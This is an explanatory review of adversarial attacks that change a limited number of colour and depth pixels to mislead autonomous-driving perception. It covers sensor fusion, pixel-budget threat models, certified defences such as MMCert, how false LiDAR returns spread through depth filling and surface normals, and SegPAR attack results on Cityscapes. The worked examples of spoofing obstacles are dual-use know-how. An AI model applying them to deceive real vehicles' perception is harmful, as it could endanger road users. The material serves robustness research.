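# Adversarial changes to a limited number of camera and depth pixels in autonomous driving

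## How cars combine camera and depth data, and why small changes can mislead them

An adversarial pixel attack on a self-driving car deliberately changes a limited number of pixels in the images the car's software uses to locate the road and the objects on it. The attacker chooses the pixels and their new values so that the software labels the scene wrongly, for instance by labelling a pedestrian as background. Many cars combine a colour image from a camera with a depth image, in which each pixel holds one distance, and an attacker may be able to change either or both. One way to describe the attacker's power is to give the maximum number of colour pixels and the maximum number of depth pixels that the attacker can change to any value.

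*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a pipeline in which perception feeds planning and planning feeds control. A missed obstacle therefore leads to a bad planned path, and then to a wrong steering or braking command.

### From light and laser pulses to two images

A camera is a passive sensor: it measures light that arrives from the scene. Its chip is a grid of light-sensitive cells, and the colour image holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, gives the geometry. A point that lies X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres above or below it and Z metres ahead lands at the pixel

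$$u = \alpha \frac{X}{Z} + u_0, \qquad v = \beta \frac{Y}{Z} + v_0,$$

where α and β are the focal length measured in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the image centre. Dividing by Z throws the distance away. With α = 700 and u₀ = 621, a point 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead falls in column 691, and so does a point 4 metres to the side and 40 metres ahead. A single image can't separate the two unless the software assumes something extra, such as the true size of a car.

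LiDAR directly measures the distance that a camera image lacks. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The light travels out and back, so the distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time of flight. A surface 30 metres away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. If the pulse seems to come back 100 nanoseconds early, the sensor records the surface 15 metres too close. The output is a point cloud, a set of 3D positions.

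To turn a point cloud into a depth image, software applies the projection formula to every point and writes the point's distance into the pixel where it lands. Some LiDARs also produce an image directly. *TriLICT* (Zhang, Sier and colleagues, 2026) used one that stores each distance in millimetres and writes zero where no valid reflection came back. Projected points are usually sparser than camera pixels, and some systems fill the gaps by interpolation.

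Two cameras side by side offer another route. A nearby object appears at clearly different columns in the left and right images, a distant one at almost the same column. This difference is the disparity d, and depth follows from

$$z = \frac{bf}{d},$$

where b is the distance between the cameras and f the focal length in pixels. Take b = 0.5 metres and f = 700. A disparity of 35 pixels means 10 metres, and 7 pixels means 50 metres. Misjudging the disparity by one pixel, 34 in place of 35, shifts the near object by about 30 centimetres, but 6 in place of 7 shifts the far one by more than 8 metres. The hard part is finding which pixel in one image matches which in the other. Gammelli and colleagues list repeated patterns, blank surfaces and hidden objects as causes of false matches, and any false match becomes a false depth. Stereo depth is therefore open to attack through the colour images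 alone.

Studies in this field often use road scenes from the KITTI Road dataset. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes each scene as a colour image of 375 × 1,242 pixels (465,750 in total) with three values per pixel, and a depth image of the same size with one value per pixel.

### What the software outputs, and how to score it

Road segmentation labels every pixel of the image, in the simplest case as "free road" or "not free road". Object detection produces a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A box in the image needs four numbers, while a box in space needs seven: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces.

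The usual score for both tasks is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For segmentation this equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP counts road pixels that the network labels as road, FP counts other pixels that it labels as road, and FN counts road pixels that it misses. Suppose a 10 × 10 image contains 10 road pixels, and the network labels 10 pixels as road, 8 of them correctly. Then TP = 8, FP = 2 and FN = 2, so IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. Plain accuracy for the same prediction is 96 per cent, because it also counts the 88 background pixels that the network labels correctly. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over the classes. Background scores 88/92, or 0.96, so mIoU here is 0.81.

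A box's IoU falls quickly when the box is misplaced. If a box of 100 × 100 pixels is shifted sideways by half its width, it overlaps its original position by 5,000 pixels out of a union of 15,000, so the IoU is one third.

### Where the two kinds of data meet

Sensor fusion is the combining of data from several sensors into one perception result, and designs differ mainly in when the combining happens.

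In early fusion, software aligns the depth values with the camera's pixel grid and adds them to the colour image as a fourth number per pixel, so that one network receives the raw data from both sensors. The network can then learn fine relations between colour and distance, but the sensors need exact calibration, because a small alignment error pairs one object's distance with its neighbour's colours. *InterFuserDVS* (2026), a paper on a driving system with an additional motion-sensitive camera, describes another risk, "modality collapse", in which the network learns to ignore the weaker sensor.

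Intermediate fusion uses a separate network for each sensor to extract features (patterns of edges, surfaces and shapes), then merges them. Zhang and colleagues call this the dominant approach and follow it. The road-segmentation network in Wang and colleagues' experiments also works this way. It uses the depth image to compute which way each surface faces, then merges that information with features from the colour image. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), intermediate fusion depends less on exact calibration than early fusion does.

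Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then combines their detections. A typical rule, described by Khan and colleagues, projects each LiDAR box into the camera image and treats it as the same object as a camera box when their IoU exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the box shifted by half its width would not be matched. Late fusion copes well when one sensor fails, but it can't use the fine relations between camera and depth data that early fusion can learn. The boundaries between these designs are loose. PointPainting, for example, attaches class scores from the camera to LiDAR points. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion techniques, reports that some researchers class it as early fusion and others place it between early and intermediate fusion.

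Cars on the road use either a mix of sensors or cameras alone. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2024) gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, which measure distance and speed with radio waves. Waymo (2026) announced fully driverless operation with this system in February 2026, with LiDAR and radar as backup where rain, dirt or ice may limit a camera's view. The first vehicle to carry the system is the Ojai, according to Waymo's *Welcoming riders in the Ojai* (2026). *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while most other makers combine many sensor types. In a camera-only car, any depth estimate comes from the colour images, so someone attacking the car's vision can change only colour pixels. Waymo's current cameras have 17 megapixels, about 36 times as many pixels as a KITTI image has, so the same number of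 changed pixels would be a far smaller share of the picture.

### Bounding the change

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that the model gives a wrong answer for x + δ. Without a limit on δ the idea is empty, since an attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of a different road. Researchers usually limit one of these quantities:

- the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ bound);
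- the sum of the squares of all the changes, or its square root (the ℓ2 bound);
- the number of changed pixels, with no limit on how much each one changes (the ℓ0 or pixel-count bound).

They rank the same changes very differently. The table compares two edits to a KITTI colour image, where all three colour values of each edited pixel change together.

| Edit | Largest change | Sum of squared changes | Pixels changed |
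| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value rises by 1 step out of 255 | 1 | 1,397,250 | 465,750 |
| 20 pixels go from black to white | 255 | 3,901,500 | 20 |

A person would not notice a slight brightening of the whole image and might not notice 20 white dots. A limit on the largest change to any pixel allows only the brightening, while a tight limit on the number of changed pixels allows only the dots. Limiting the number of pixels better suits physical interference with a sensor. A sticker can turn a grey pixel black, and a false laser return can move a depth pixel from 60 metres to 5, so a small limit on the change per pixel would rule out both. Counting pixels also avoids having to decide how many metres of depth equal one step of brightness. Wang and colleagues chose to count pixels because the method carries over easily from one kind of data to another, and they set a separate limit for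 each sensor.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which pixels matter most. An attacker who can only submit inputs or watch outputs is limited to a black-box attack. Some black-box methods need very little access to the model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred camera images and simulated an extra lens in front of the camera without using the parameters of the models they tested.

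One harmful δ within the bound shows that the model is vulnerable on that input. If every attack tried fails, that is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because a better attack may exist. Wang and colleagues cite several works in which stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, broke defences that had looked sound in tests, with the exception of training on attacked examples. A certificate is a proof that no change within the stated bound can alter a given prediction, so it holds against every attacker, including one who knows the whole model. However, failing to find a certificate for 100 pixels does not mean that a successful attack with 100 pixels exists.

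### A linear score over two sensors

Suppose that the software decides whether the lane ahead is free by adding up contributions from all the colour and depth pixels. A positive total means "free", and on a particular frame the total is 1.0, so the decision flips when the score falls by 1.0. Suppose also that changing one colour pixel can lower the score by at most 0.05, and changing one depth pixel by at most 0.08. An attacker who changes r₁ colour pixels and r₂ depth pixels succeeds when

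$$0.05\,r_1 + 0.08\,r_2 \geq 1.0.$$

Changing 20 colour pixels, about one in every 23,000 in a KITTI colour image, is enough to mislead the system. Changing 13 depth pixels is also enough and lowers the score by 1.04. Changing a mixture of 10 colour and 7 depth pixels has a similar effect, lowering the score by 1.06.

Each pixel has little influence here, but the attack works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. If random noise hit the same 20 colour pixels, each time raising or lowering the score by 0.05 with equal chance, all 20 would have to lower the score to flip the decision, a chance of about one in a million. Good performance under ordinary noise is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an attack. Smaller changes add up the same way. If moving a pixel through all 255 steps of brightness lowers the score by 0.05, then a single step lowers it by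 about 0.0002, and changing 5,100 pixels by one step each lowers the score as much as changing 20 pixels by all 255.

The inequality also gives a certificate, which is a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. Changing 19 colour pixels can lower the score by at most 0.95, and changing 10 colour and 6 depth pixels can lower it by at most 0.98, so neither size of attack can succeed. For a linear score the bound is exact, so 19 colour pixels are too few for an attack and 20 are enough. A white-box attacker can read each pixel's contribution from the model, while a black-box attacker who can see the score needs roughly one trial per pixel to measure the contributions, or about 931,500 trials for the two KITTI images together.

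Adding a depth sensor can make the car easier or harder to attack, depending on how much the depth image raises the score. Suppose a camera-only system has the same margin of 1.0, so that an attacker must change 20 colour pixels to mislead it. If a depth image is added but contributes nothing to the score on this frame, the attacker can change 13 depth pixels instead. If the depth image strongly supports the conclusion that the lane is free and raises the score to 1.8, the attacker needs 36 colour pixels or 23 depth pixels, both more than the original 20. At a score of 1.6, 20 depth pixels are enough, which matches the camera-only system. Against an attacker who can reach both sensors, the depth sensor therefore helps on this frame only if it adds more than 0.6 to the margin. Against an attacker who can reach only the camera, any increase helps, provided that the colour pixels keep the same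 influence.

In late fusion, the rule for settling disagreements between detectors determines whether hiding an object or inventing one takes fewer altered pixels. Suppose each sensor has its own detector, and changing 20 colour pixels fools one while changing 13 depth pixels fools the other, whether to hide an object or to invent one. If the car brakes when either detector reports an obstacle, hiding an obstacle takes all 33 pixels, but inventing one takes only 13. If the car brakes only when both agree, hiding one takes 13 and inventing one takes 33. Khan and colleagues argue more generally that attackers can target the logic that reconciles the sensors, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds that they can also target the steps that align and project the data.

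A second sensor helps most clearly when something other than an attacker degrades the first. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to segment cars and pedestrians with a camera alone and with a camera plus LiDAR images. At night the LiDAR images raised mIoU from 52.6 to 74.0 per cent. By day they made no real difference (80.4 per cent with them and 80.6 without). The LiDAR images held reflectivity and near-infrared brightness as well as distance, so the improvement can't be attributed to depth alone. Darkness weakens the camera but leaves the laser measurements largely intact. The result is therefore good evidence that a second sensor helps in bad conditions, but only weak evidence that it protects against an attacker, who can choose which pixels to change.

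### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Neural networks have non-linear steps between their linear ones, so changing some pixels can strengthen or weaken the effect of changing others. Changing twenty pixels can therefore do much more or much less than twenty times the damage of changing one. For example, max pooling, a common non-linear step, keeps only the largest value in each small window, so one extreme value can displace all the others in its window, while a second may add nothing.

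Processing before and inside the network also spreads or absorbs changes. The direction a surface faces depends on several neighbouring depths, so in the road network that Wang and colleagues used, one false depth pixel can disturb the computed surface around it. Interpolation between sparse LiDAR points has a similar effect. Filters can absorb changes instead. Zhou and colleagues found that camera attacks hurt camera-radar systems far more than radar attacks did, and they partly credit the filtering of radar points. If a network has learned to ignore its depth input, the 0.08 in the example shrinks to almost nothing, which removes both the depth attack and the benefit of the sensor.

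Segmentation assigns a label to each of the 465,750 pixels in a KITTI image. Each decision has its own margin, so an attack has no single score to push below zero, and changing one input pixel can affect many labels. An attack may flip a few labels at the edge of the road and barely change the IoU, or it may flip a connected stretch of lane, and the number of changed inputs does not determine which happens.

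Finding the worst case also becomes much harder. In the linear example, the attacker sorts the pixels by influence and takes the top 20. When pixels interact, the 20 that do the most damage together may not be the 20 that do the most damage individually. There are about 10⁹⁵ ways to choose 20 pixels from a KITTI image, even before choosing their new values. Attackers search a tiny part of that space and may miss the worst case, but a defender who wants a certificate has to cover all of it, which is impossible by checking cases one at a time.

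## Counting changed pixels in a colour image and a depth image

A certificate has to cover every change an attacker may make, so it needs an exact description of those changes. The KITTI Road dataset provides a concrete input for such a description. KITTI's *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013* (2013) lists 289 training and 290 test images of city roads, some unmarked, some marked and some with several marked lanes. People labelled the road area by hand, but KITTI publishes these labels only for the training images, so anyone who tests a defence has to hold back part of the 289. The experiments with MMCert, a two-sensor defence proposed by Wang and colleagues, used 231 scenes for training and 58 for testing.

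*Depth Matters* (2024), a paper on a newer road network, gives a size of 375 × 1,242 pixels for every pair of colour and depth images. *Road Segmentation with Image-LiDAR Data Fusion* (2019) reports that the images vary in size, and its method resizes them to 384 × 1,248. The calculations below use the nominal size of 375 × 1,242, or 465,750 pixels per image.

### The allowed set

Write C for the colour image and D for the depth image of one scene. In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, a white-box attacker may change up to r₁ pixels of C and up to r₂ pixels of D, each to any value. For the colour image alone, the possible results form the set

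$$\mathcal{S}(C, r_1) = \{C' : C' \text{ differs from } C \text{ in at most } r_1 \text{ pixels}\},$$

and S(D, r₂) is the matching set for the depth image. The attacker may present the network with any pair from the product of the two sets:

$$(C', D') \in \mathcal{S}(C, r_1) \times \mathcal{S}(D, r_2).$$

Because the set is a product, the pixels changed in one image do not restrict which pixels can change in the other. For example, ten changed colour pixels may lie on the kerb while forty changed depth pixels lie in the middle of the lane. The set also includes changes caused by an object that disturbs both images at the same spot, provided that each count is within its limit.

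Take r₁ = 10 changed pixels in the colour image and r₂ = 40 in the depth image, written (10, 40). There are about 10²²⁹ ways to choose the positions of these 50 pixels, not counting their possible new values. In their main road tests, Wang and colleagues allowed one to four times as many changed pixels in the depth image as in the colour image, so the ratio in (10, 40) is the highest they used in those tests.

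### Why two budgets are not one

It is tempting to add the budgets and say that the attacker may change 50 pixels in total. That allows much more:

| Colour pixels changed | Depth pixels changed | Within (10, 40)? | Within a total of 50? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 | yes | yes |
| 25 | 25 | no | yes |
| 50 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0 | 50 | no | yes |

If someone draws 50 pixels at random from the two images together, the chance of getting exactly 10 colour and 40 depth pixels is about one in 110,000, so nearly all the ways to change 50 pixels lie outside the threat model. The total would have to be 10 or less to stay within the limits of 10 colour and 40 depth pixels, because a total of 11 would allow 11 colour changes. However, a total of 10 leaves out most of the depth changes that the defence should cover.

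Replacing the two budgets with their total overstates how far the attacker can lower the linear score from the previous section. In that example, one colour pixel could lower the score by 0.05 and one depth pixel by 0.08. The attacker can lower it by at most 3.7 with budgets of 10 colour pixels and 40 depth pixels, and by 4.0 with a total budget of 50, by changing only depth pixels. A frame with a score of 3.8 is therefore safe under the two budgets, but a defender who uses the total can't prove it. The gap is larger when the sensor with the smaller budget has more effect per pixel. If a colour pixel could lower the score by 0.20 and a depth pixel by 0.02, the largest reductions would be 2.8 under the two budgets and 10 under the total.

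Wang and colleagues compare MMCert with a method that puts the pixels of both images in one list. The method's weakness is that its guarantee depends only on the sum r₁ + r₂, so the guarantee is the same for (10, 40), (25, 25) and (50, 0).

A single total better describes an attacker who can divide changes freely between the sensors, with the same effort per pixel in each. To cover every split of a total of 50, separate budgets would have to allow 50 changes in each image, which permits 100 altogether. But interfering with a camera usually takes different equipment from interfering with a LiDAR. Separate limits fit that situation, because a sticker that is easy to enlarge doesn't make extra laser returns any easier to produce.

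### Modifying, adding and deleting

Wang and colleagues define their threat model for lists of any element type, such as pixels, video frames or 3D points, and distinguish three operations. The table shows each operation applied to a list of 100,000 elements with a budget of 40.

| Operation | Elements after the attack | Original elements still intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modification: replace elements | 100,000 | 99,960 |
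| Addition: insert new elements | 100,040 | 100,000 |
| Deletion: remove elements | 99,960 | 99,960 |

An attacker can modify pixels in an image on a fixed grid but cannot add or delete them, because the network takes exactly 375 rows of 1,242 pixels. Blacking out a pixel counts as modifying it. A point cloud has no fixed length, so an attacker can also add points that belong to no object or delete points by suppressing the reflection from a real object. Modifying a point means making it appear at the wrong distance. Modification removes a true element and adds a false one, and MMCert's guarantees were weakest against it in Wang and colleagues' tests on video with sound.

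Once software has projected the cloud into a depth image, all three operations change pixels. Adding a point fills an empty pixel, and deleting one leaves its pixel empty. A point at a false distance usually changes two pixels, because the LiDAR and the camera sit in different places. Suppose the LiDAR is 0.3 metres above a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, and a level beam that should return from 30 metres seems to return from 5 metres. In the camera's view the point moves up by 700 × 0.3 × (1/5 − 1/30) = 35 rows, so one pixel loses its depth and another gains a false one. A limit of 40 changed depth pixels therefore allows 20 such returns, if the changes are counted before any further processing.

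### What counts as one changed pixel

Wang and colleagues count a colour pixel as one element, so r₁ = 10 allows changes to 30 numbers. If they had counted each number separately, a budget of 10 would cover only three whole pixels and one number in a fourth. A guarantee for 10 pixels also covers any 10 single numbers, but a guarantee for 10 numbers does not cover 10 whole pixels. Physical interference rarely changes only a pixel's red value, so whole pixels are the more natural unit. The same applies to depth data with several numbers per pixel, such as the LiDAR image in *Deep Representation Learning for Road Detection through Siamese Network* (2019), where each pixel holds the three coordinates of a point.

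The count also depends on the processing stage at which pixels are counted. If software resizes an image from 375 × 1,242 to 384 × 1,248 pixels by interpolation, one changed pixel usually affects four in the result, so ten changed pixels in the camera's image become about 40 in the network's input.

"Any value" means any value that the file can hold. A colour pixel can take about 16.8 million values. The depth files for SNE-RoadSeg, the road network in Wang and colleagues' experiments, store whole millimetres in 16 bits, so a depth pixel can take 65,536 values, from 0 to 65.535 metres. An attacker using a laser may be able to produce only some of these depths. A guarantee that covers all values still holds against that attacker, though it may be weaker than one designed for only the depths the laser can produce.

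Zero is a legal depth value, but software commonly writes it where no return came back. Most pixels in a raw depth image have no return. In *Sparsity Invariant CNNs*, Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017) found returns in only 4.0 per cent of the pixels of KITTI scans, or about 18,600 pixels per image. If "missing" counts as a value, the attacker may erase returns or add them at any of the other 447,000 pixels, including those between the scan lines, where a real LiDAR takes no measurements.

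Zeros that stand for missing data also cause problems without an attacker. Uhrig and colleagues point out that the network has to learn which zeros are real measurements, and that the number of possible patterns of missing pixels grows exponentially with the size of the filter. A 3 × 3 window has 512. Ordinary resizing is worse, because averaging one return at 20 metres with three empty pixels produces a false surface at 5 metres. *Sparse and Dense Data with CNNs* (2018) avoids this by keeping the largest depth in each block when shrinking the image, but a single false distant return can then hide every nearer return in its block.

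The definition allows changed pixels anywhere, whereas a sticker changes a connected region. A 20 × 20 patch has 435,388 possible positions in a KITTI image, while 400 scattered pixels can be arranged in about 10¹³⁹⁸ ways. A guarantee for any 400 pixels covers every such patch. A defence built for patches can take advantage of having far fewer cases to handle, but then it doesn't protect against scattered changes.

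### How the depth images for SNE-RoadSeg came about

*SNE-RoadSeg* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that free road is roughly a plane, so its points have similar surface normals (arrows at right angles to the surface). It converts the depth image into an image of normals. One network extracts features from the colour image, and an identical network extracts features from the normals. It then adds the two sets of features element by element at several scales, and a decoder turns the sums into a probability of free road for each pixel. Because the features are summed, a change in the colour image and a change in the depth image can shift the same feature in the same direction, much as in the linear score.

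The documentation of *SNE-RoadSeg2*, a version of the official code by the developer Charmve (2020), states that the published depth images come from the LiDAR data in KITTI Road. It doesn't name the method that filled the gaps between returns. KITTI's leaderboard doesn't show the LiDAR source, because it marks methods that use laser scans or stereo pairs but has neither mark on its entry for SNE-RoadSeg.

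Some of the empty depth pixels must have been filled in. Fan and colleagues describe their input as dense, and their method compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours. If returns covered 4 per cent of the pixels at random, the chance of a pixel and the four pixels beside, above and below it all holding returns would be about one in ten million, so a typical image would contain no such group.

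### One false return in a filled depth image

A well-documented filling method shows what can happen to a false return, though it may not be the one behind the SNE-RoadSeg files. Ku, Harakeh and Waslander (2018), in *In Defense of Classical Image Processing*, fill KITTI scans without any learned network. Their main steps are:

1. Replace each depth d by 100 − d, so that near points get large values.
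2. Spread every return over a diamond of 13 pixels in a 5 × 5 window. Where diamonds overlap, the nearer depth wins.
3. Close small gaps, then fill larger ones from nearby values.
4. Replace each pixel by the median of the 5 × 5 window around it, to remove outliers.
5. Blur the result with another 5 × 5 window and convert back to depth.

Suppose a flat wall is 30 metres ahead, and its true returns fill all the pixels around a single false return at 5 metres. Step 1 gives the wall the value 70 and the false return 95, so in step 2 the false return spreads to all 13 pixels of its diamond. The median filter then removes the false value from every pixel except the centre one, where the window contains 13 false values and 12 true ones. A blur with common weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1 in each direction, divided by 16) reduces the false 5-metre object to a shallow bump at 26.5 metres.

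When two false returns are in the same row, two columns apart, their diamonds merge and step 3 closes the gaps between them. The resulting block is large enough to override the wall's depth values over a wider area.

| | One false return | Two false returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels at 5 metres before the median filter | 13 | 23 |
| Pixels at 5 metres after the median filter | 1 | 13 |
| Depth at the centre after the blur | 26.5 m | 8.5 m |
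| Depth pixels changed in the final image | 25 | 69 |

This calculation is for an idealised wall, but it shows why counting returns is not the same as counting depth pixels. With r₂ = 40, the budget allows the single return, which is nearly harmless here, but not the pair, which creates an obstacle. Doubling the number of returns also did far more than double the damage. The direction of the error matters too, because a false return at 60 metres, behind the wall, usually disappears. Its value after inversion is 40, and the wall's value of 70 replaces it wherever the diamond around a true return reaches it.

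Ku and colleagues chose their filters for accuracy on ordinary scans, where the median and the blur together cut the typical error from 1,512 to 1,351 millimetres. A false return spreads differently in the network used by Uhrig and colleagues, which averages only over the pixels with returns. The network's first window measures 11 × 11 pixels and would hold about five returns at KITTI's density, so one false return can make up a fifth of the average.

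Wang and colleagues apply r₂ to the dataset's depth image, which has already been filled in. A defender who wants to limit laser returns could instead count pixels in the raw, sparse image and treat the filling as part of the model. The guarantee would then apply to something closer to what a laser attacker controls, but the defence would have to work with an image that is 96 per cent empty.

### From depth pixels to surface normals

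Calculating the normals spreads a change further. For each pixel, Fan and colleagues first measure how the inverse depth 1/Z changes across the image, in the simplest version by

$$g_x = \frac{1}{Z(x-1,y)} - \frac{1}{Z(x+1,y)}, \qquad g_y = \frac{1}{Z(x,y-1)} - \frac{1}{Z(x,y+1)}.$$

Each neighbouring point i then gives one candidate for the normal:

$$\mathbf{n}_i = \left(a,\; b,\; -\frac{a\,\Delta X_i + b\,\Delta Y_i}{\Delta Z_i}\right), \quad \text{with } a = f_x g_x \text{ and } b = f_y g_y,$$

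where f_x and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels, and ΔX, ΔY and ΔZ are the differences in position between the neighbour and the point itself. The software scales the candidates to equal length and finds the direction that agrees best with all of them. The code of *USNet* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2022), a later road network that takes over this step from SNE-RoadSeg, uses the eight surrounding pixels as neighbours. One false depth pixel therefore enters nine normals, in three different ways:

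- At the false pixel itself, g_x and g_y remain correct, but all eight candidates have a wrong third component.
- At the four pixels directly beside, above and below it, g_x or g_y is wrong, and all eight candidates share that error.
- At the four diagonal neighbours, only one candidate in eight is wrong.

The errors can be large. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels is 1.6 metres above a flat road, 1/Z is 0.05 at a distance of 20 metres and changes by only about 0.0009 from one row to the next. The size of g_y is therefore about 0.0018, while g_x is zero, so the normal has no sideways part. If one depth pixel is changed from 20 metres to 5, the size of g_x rises to 0.15 at the pixels to its left and right. The sideways part of the normal at those pixels becomes 84 times as large as the vertical part, so the road there appears to face sideways.

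The spacing of changed depth pixels affects how many normals they can disturb. Forty isolated depth pixels can disturb 360 normals, while 40 in a 5 × 8 block can disturb only 70. In the wall example, the single false return changed 25 depth pixels and can disturb 49 normals, and the pair can disturb 109. Changes to colour pixels don't spread in this way before they reach the network, so changing 10 colour pixels is not the same amount of interference as changing 10 depth pixels. On KITTI images, the *USNet* code sets all depths above the camera's optical centre to zero before it calculates the normals, so depth changes there count towards the budget but have no effect.

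*SNE-RoadSeg+* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) revised the calculation because the original assumes that any two candidates differ by less than 90 degrees. This assumption can fail at the edges of objects, and a false depth creates such an edge. The revision lowered the average error on outdoor scenes from 15.4 to 15.1 degrees. The revised calculation still uses the same g_x and g_y for every candidate, so a false pixel directly beside, above or below can corrupt all of them.

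### What a pixel count describes well and badly

A pixel count suits small stickers, false laser returns, specks of dirt on the lens and faulty sensor cells, because all of these can change a few pixels by a large amount. However, the same sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a square with sides of about 9 centimetres covers 10 colour pixels at 20 metres, 40 at 10 metres and 160 at 5 metres. A pixel budget large enough for the sticker in one frame may therefore be too small a second later. The budget also applies to each frame separately, so an attacker who can keep interfering has the full budget again in the next frame.

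The mismatch is clearest for faint changes across the whole image. A budget large enough to allow a slight change of lighting, like the brightening in the previous section, would also let the attacker replace the entire picture. The depth files have the same problem because they store distances in millimetres. A one-millimetre error in every pixel exceeds any realistic budget but makes no difference to driving.

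Small movements can also change many pixels. Turning the camera by 0.08 degrees shifts the picture by about one pixel and can change most of the values in a textured scene, even though every object remains in view. A slight LiDAR-camera alignment error shifts the projected returns in a similar way. For these cases, limiting the angle or distance of the movement makes more sense than limiting the number of changed pixels.

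## Attacks that change a few per cent of the pixels in street scenes

Researchers first tested attacks that change a limited number of pixels on pictures with a single label, such as "cat" or "truck". The saliency-map attack of 2016 ranked pixels by the network's gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input value, and changed the highest-ranked pixels. Instead of the gradient, the one-pixel attack of 2019 used an evolutionary search, which keeps the better of many candidate changes and recombines them. It rarely works on larger pictures. *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) tested it against six image classifiers, and it succeeded on only 8 to 14 per cent of the images.

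Two later attacks are now standard. Sparse-RS (2022) is a random search that swaps some of the changed pixels for others picked at random and keeps the swap only if the network does worse. Sparse-PGD (sPGD, 2024) is a white-box attack that follows the gradient to adjust both the new pixel values and a score for each pixel that determines whether that pixel changes.

Most work on segmentation has limited something other than the number of changed pixels. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) limited how much any pixel value could change in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, which they describe as the first rigorous evaluation of such attacks. Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, limited the number of changed pixels and tested an attacker who sees only the label that the network gives each pixel.

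### How SegPAR selects pixels

Write x for the image, x′ for the changed image, N for the number of pixels and f(x)ᵢ for the label of pixel i. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')_i \neq f(x)_i\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_0 \leq \epsilon,$$

where the sum counts the pixels whose label changes and ε is the pixel budget. The attacker really wants to lower mIoU, but that score jumps as labels flip and requires the true labels, which the attacker lacks. The share of changed labels is a substitute, and not a perfect one. If road fills a third of a scene and traffic lights fill a thousandth, relabelling every traffic light barely moves the share, although both classes count equally in mIoU.

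SegPAR grew out of RFPAR, the attack that Song, Ko and Jung proposed. In RFPAR a small network, called the agent, picks pixels and colours, receives a reward when the victim's output gets worse, and learns from this by trial and error. The agent works on the whole image at once. On segmentation, Song and colleagues found that it spent most of its queries on a few regions that were easy to disturb. SegPAR searches class by class instead:

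1. Query the clean image and record the region that the victim assigns to each class.
2. Crop a box around each region and give the crop to the agent.
3. Let the agent assign a probability to every pixel in the region, draw pixels accordingly, and set each colour value of a drawn pixel to 0 or 255. Pixels of other classes in the same box get probability zero.
4. Query the victim with the changed image, calculate a reward for each class, update the agent and store the best result.
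5. When the reward stops improving, start a fresh agent on the best image so far and add more pixels.

Each changed pixel therefore takes one of eight colours, including black and white.

The reward needed repair as well. The obvious choice is to count every label that changes between one step and the next, but this also rewards the agent for undoing its own work. SegPAR compares each label with the victim's original answer:

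| Effect of a step on one pixel | Obvious reward | SegPAR's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original label becomes a wrong one | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong label returns to the original | +1 | −1 |
| One wrong label becomes another | +1 | 0 |
| Label stays the same | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one step makes 100 correct pixels wrong, corrects 80 wrong ones and moves 50 from one wrong label to another, while an alternative step only makes 60 correct pixels wrong. A reward that counts every changed label gives the first step the higher score, 230 against 60. SegPAR's reward gives the first step 20 and the second 60, which matches the net increase in wrong pixels.

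On street scenes, the new reward isn't enough without the class-by-class search. When Song and colleagues used RFPAR with the new reward to attack the network DeepLabV3, mIoU fell to 0.210, compared with 0.176 under the old reward, though RFPAR also changed fewer pixels (3.56 per cent against 4.51). Their explanation is that few trials on a large image produce any net gain, so the agent has little to learn from. Searching within one class at a time narrows the area and makes useful trials more common.

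### Results on Cityscapes

Cityscapes is a dataset of road scenes from car-mounted cameras, with 19 classes and 500 validation images. Song and colleagues attacked 100 of these images, chosen at random, with at most 1,000 queries per image and a target of 5 per cent of the pixels in each class region. Two of the networks they tested, PSPNet and DeepLabV3, are convolutional, so they build features from small windows of neighbouring pixels. SegFormer and SETR are transformers, which can relate distant parts of the image directly.

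| Network | mIoU, clean | mIoU after RFPAR | mIoU after SegPAR | Share changed by SegPAR | Pixels changed by SegPAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 3.53% | about 74,000 |
| DeepLabV3 | 0.798 | 0.176 | 0.101 | 3.33% | about 70,000 |
| SegFormer | 0.802 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 3.96% | about 83,000 |
| SETR | 0.780 | 0.527 | 0.481 | 3.89% | about 82,000 |

RFPAR changed more pixels than SegPAR on every network, between 4.5 and 4.6 per cent.

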